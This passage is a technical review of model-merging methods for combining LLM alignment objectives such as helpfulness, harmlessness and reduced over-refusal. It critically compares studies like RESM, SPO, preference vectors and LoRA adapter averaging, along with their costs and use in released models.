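Most of RESM's gain on Llama comes from reduced over-refusal, as with the sequential results from the same study. RESM answered 69.3% of harmless prompts, up from 27.0% before training. It did worse on safe responses than both the mixture and the untrained model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it trails the mixtures on helpfulness. Without the over-refusal benchmark, RESM's gain on Llama falls to about 3.0%, compared with 2.4% for the mixture. Most of the remaining lead comes from 13 more honest answers out of 500, which could be chance. The lead on Mistral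 is more robust. Without the over-refusal benchmark, RESM gains 3.4% on Mistral and the mixture gains 2.2%, although RESM was slightly less honest than the original model.

RESM answered a larger share of the harmless prompts than any of its five component models, none of which exceeded 58.9%, possibly because the merge combines several changes that each reduce over-refusal and so moves the model further than any single run did. The study doesn't match the merges and mixtures on distance from the starting model, so some of the difference between their results may come from how far each one moved the model.

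RESM's two additions to TSVM, outlier weights and a rank rule, look useful but small. On Llama, TSVM alone gained 13.0%. The gain was 13.6% with only the rank rule added, 13.7% with only the outlier weights, and 15.0% with both. Yang and colleagues developed and evaluated the method on the same benchmarks, so a test on new ones would be more convincing.

### A common start instead of a chain of stages

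When datasets arrive one after another, Yang and colleagues advise developers to train a separate model on each new dataset, starting each time from the original model rather than the latest one, and then merge the results.

Starting each training run from the original model gives each dataset its own task vector, so the developer can reweight or remove an objective later, and the order in which the datasets arrived doesn't matter. With sequential training, the task vector from the original model to the stage 3 model already contains the changes from stages 1 and 2, so merging it with the outputs of those stages would count the early changes several times.

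In the paper's test of this advice, RESM gained 14.6% on Llama and 2.8% on Mistral, compared with 12.2% and 0.35% for the three-stage sequence. Results for the other merging methods support the advice much less. Counting RESM, seven of 13 merges beat the sequence on Llama, but only RESM and a plain average of the weights did on Mistral. Without the over-refusal benchmark, RESM scores about 0.4% above the original Llama model and the sequence scores 0.6% below it.

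Starting all the models from the same checkpoint is easier to manage, but the choice of merging method seems to matter more than the choice between merging and sequential training. That would make sense if merging and sequential training both approximately optimize the same sum of rewards.

### When one model contributes refusals

Lou and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about merging. They trained one DPO model on helpfulness and another on harmlessness, using their data with added refusals, and merged the two. Their constrained sequential method, SPO, beat the merged model in 79.0% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts from AlpacaEval, but in only 41.2% on harmlessness prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

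Lou and colleagues suggest that the harmless model dominates the merge because harmless responses follow simpler patterns, such as refusals. They conclude that merging is a poor way to combine conflicting objectives. The explanation is plausible, because refusals can dominate a data mixture for much the same reason, but Lou and colleagues didn't test it by varying the merge weights. If the harmless model dominates at equal weights, giving it a weight of 0.2 might restore the balance.

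Going by their numbers, the problem also doesn't seem specific to merging. SPO won 78.0% and 40.5% of comparisons against plain sequential DPO at 7 billion parameters on the same two tests. If the merged model was the same size, it performed almost identically to the sequential model. Refusals became dominant in both, as one would expect if the two procedures would ideally produce similar models and the dataset causes the problem.

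The outcome was different with four objectives from HelpSteer2. SPO beat a merge of four DPO models in 66.2% of comparisons on helpfulness, 67.7% on correctness, 73.5% on coherence and 53.3% on verbosity. Against plain sequential DPO, SPO won by less on the first three and narrowly lost on verbosity. If the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, sequential DPO would beat the merge in 54% to 67% of comparisons. This could be because an equal average keeps only a quarter of each model's change, while sequential training applies all four changes in full. Adding the task vectors instead of averaging them would have been a simple way to test this.

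Lou and colleagues also merged two reward models trained on the conflicting data. The helpfulness model was right on 67.1% of helpfulness labels and 37.1% of harmlessness labels, and the harmlessness model was right on 35.4% and 71.0%, respectively. The merged model scored 51.2% and 48.2%, no better than guessing. If both tests use the same pairs, however, no reward model could do well on both. When a pair has opposite labels, a model that is right about one is wrong about the other, so the two accuracies on such pairs always add up to 100%. The merged model's total was 99.4%, compared with 104.2% and 106.4% for the separate models, so merging lost only a little accuracy beyond what the conflict made unavoidable.

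For objectives like these, *Merge and Guide* (2025) recommends producing a range of models that trade off the objectives differently, so that a developer or user can choose among them. It argues against looking for one model that has every ability.

### Subtracting a model trained on reversed labels

One way to get an adjustable trade-off is to train on each dataset twice. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, first train a DPO model on the normal labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Subtracting the second model's weights from the first's gives a "preference vector", and the final model is

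$$\theta = \theta_0 + \eta_{\text{help}}\,(\theta_{\text{help}+}-\theta_{\text{help}-}) + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,(\theta_{\text{harm}+}-\theta_{\text{harm}-})$$

where $\theta_{\text{harm}+}$ is the model trained to be harmless. Changing the two coefficients η shifts the balance within seconds and doesn't require a graphics card.

In a test on PKU-SafeRLHF with both coefficients set to 1, GPT-4o gave the merged Llama 3.1 8B model 6.09 for helpfulness and 8.04 for harmlessness. A single DPO run on combined labels that put safety first scored 5.60 and 6.53, and BFPO scored 5.42 and 5.94. A rewarded soup of models trained by reinforcement learning was less helpful, at 5.81, but more harmless, at 8.60.

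This is weaker evidence for merging over combined labels than it first appears, because the merged model also moves much further from the starting model. Under ideal conditions, swapping the labels reverses the reward, so the difference between the models trained on original and swapped labels is twice an ordinary task vector. With both coefficients η at 1, the merged model is $\pi_0\exp\big(2(R_1+R_2)/\beta\big)$. An ordinary DPO run would need a far lower β to move as far. Liang and colleagues kept the other training settings from earlier work, so their comparison doesn't separate the benefit of merging from the benefit of a larger change. Setting both η to a quarter would match a single run better, because it gives the average of the two rewards at the original β.

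### Choosing the merge weights

Merging replaces the mixing ratio with merge weights, which take much less compute to tune because trying new weights requires only an evaluation rather than another training run. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of models. With weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two models, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Kim, Jang and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation to avoid testing them all, choosing each new batch of weights based on earlier results. A developer who tests many combinations also has to set aside some prompts for the final evaluation, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

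Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how closely a merged model matches one trained for the same trade-off. They used MODPO, a version of DPO that adds a second objective through a reward model and sets the balance with a weight $w$. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they trained LoRA adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model at values of $w$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For values in between, such as 0.3, they either averaged the two neighbouring adapters or used the nearest one. The table shows how far each method's result was, on average, from a model trained directly at the target $w$.

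| Method | Gap in helpfulness score | Gap in harmlessness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest of six trained models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three trained models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Average of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Averaging was clearly closer on harmlessness and no closer on helpfulness. In five of its ten comparisons with direct training, the difference was too large to attribute to the choice of test prompts. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore recommend training directly when the exact behaviour matters. They tested only halfway merges, with one seed per model. The neighbouring models were also close to each other, so the test was easier than merging a pure helpfulness model with a pure safety model.

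Averaging LoRA adapters has a technical trap as well. An adapter's effect is the product $BA$ of its two matrices. Tsoi and Dönmez averaged the matrices separately, which gives

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac14\big(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big)$$

instead of $\tfrac12(B_1A_1+B_2A_2)$. The two are nearly equal if both adapters started from the same random $A$ and changed it little. If they started from different random values, each objective keeps only a quarter of its change and the cross terms add noise. A developer can avoid this by using the same initial values for every adapter or by averaging the products.

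### Training models that merge well

Kim, Jang and colleagues conclude that the success of a merge depends on the models being merged as well as the merging method. They train each model on a mix of objectives. When they trained one model on 70% maths and 30% code and another on the reverse, the merged models stayed accurate on both over a wide range of merging weights. Their full method repeats the training and merging in rounds. Each round starts from the previous round's merged model, which keeps the models from drifting apart.

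Combining merging with mixing worked better than either alone in a small test. Kim, Jang and colleagues reused data ratios and merge weights chosen on a larger model and got an average score of 37.5% from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 34.1% for an equal merge and 33.4% for an equal mixture. All of these results are for SFT, and they leave later training stages to future work. DPO models may have less need for the extra step if they interfere less to begin with.

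An experiment by Aakanksha and colleagues points the same way, also with SFT. They trained one model per language, each on 15% safety data, so every model was trained on both objectives. Merging six of these models with TIES beat a single multilingual model trained on the same mixture by up to 6.6 points on harm and 3.8 on general win rate. Merging only three did better still, so adding models can lower performance even when they share objectives.

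### Costs

Training one model on each dataset takes about as many steps in total as one mixed run on all of them, and the models can be trained at the same time on separate machines. Merging reduces training when a new dataset arrives. In the earlier example of six equal datasets arriving one by one, it takes six units of training, compared with 7.25 for replay and 21 for repeated retraining. Preference vectors double the training needed for merging because they require two models per dataset. Kim, Jang and colleagues report that their one-round method takes twice as much computation as ordinary expert training, but the version with several rounds took only 70% to 75% as much because it stopped each round early.

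Merging requires the old models but not the old data, so it suits a developer who has to delete preference pairs after training. A task vector for all the weights takes as much storage as the model itself, while an adapter like the ones Bhandari and colleagues trained takes only about 0.17 gigabytes. The merged model is no larger or slower than the original.

### Merging in released models

Some developers have used merging in released models. Meta averaged Llama 3 models from runs with different data or settings at several stages, including DPO, according to its 2024 technical report. This smooths out differences between runs and isn't necessarily a way to combine separate objectives.

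Cohere's Command A, from 2025, is closer to the procedure described here. Cohere trained separate experts in areas such as code, safety and multilingual use, merged them once after SFT and again after reinforcement learning, and then gave the merged model further preference training. The earlier Cohere experiments had also tried running DPO after the merge, which produced a safer model than merging last but a lower general win rate.
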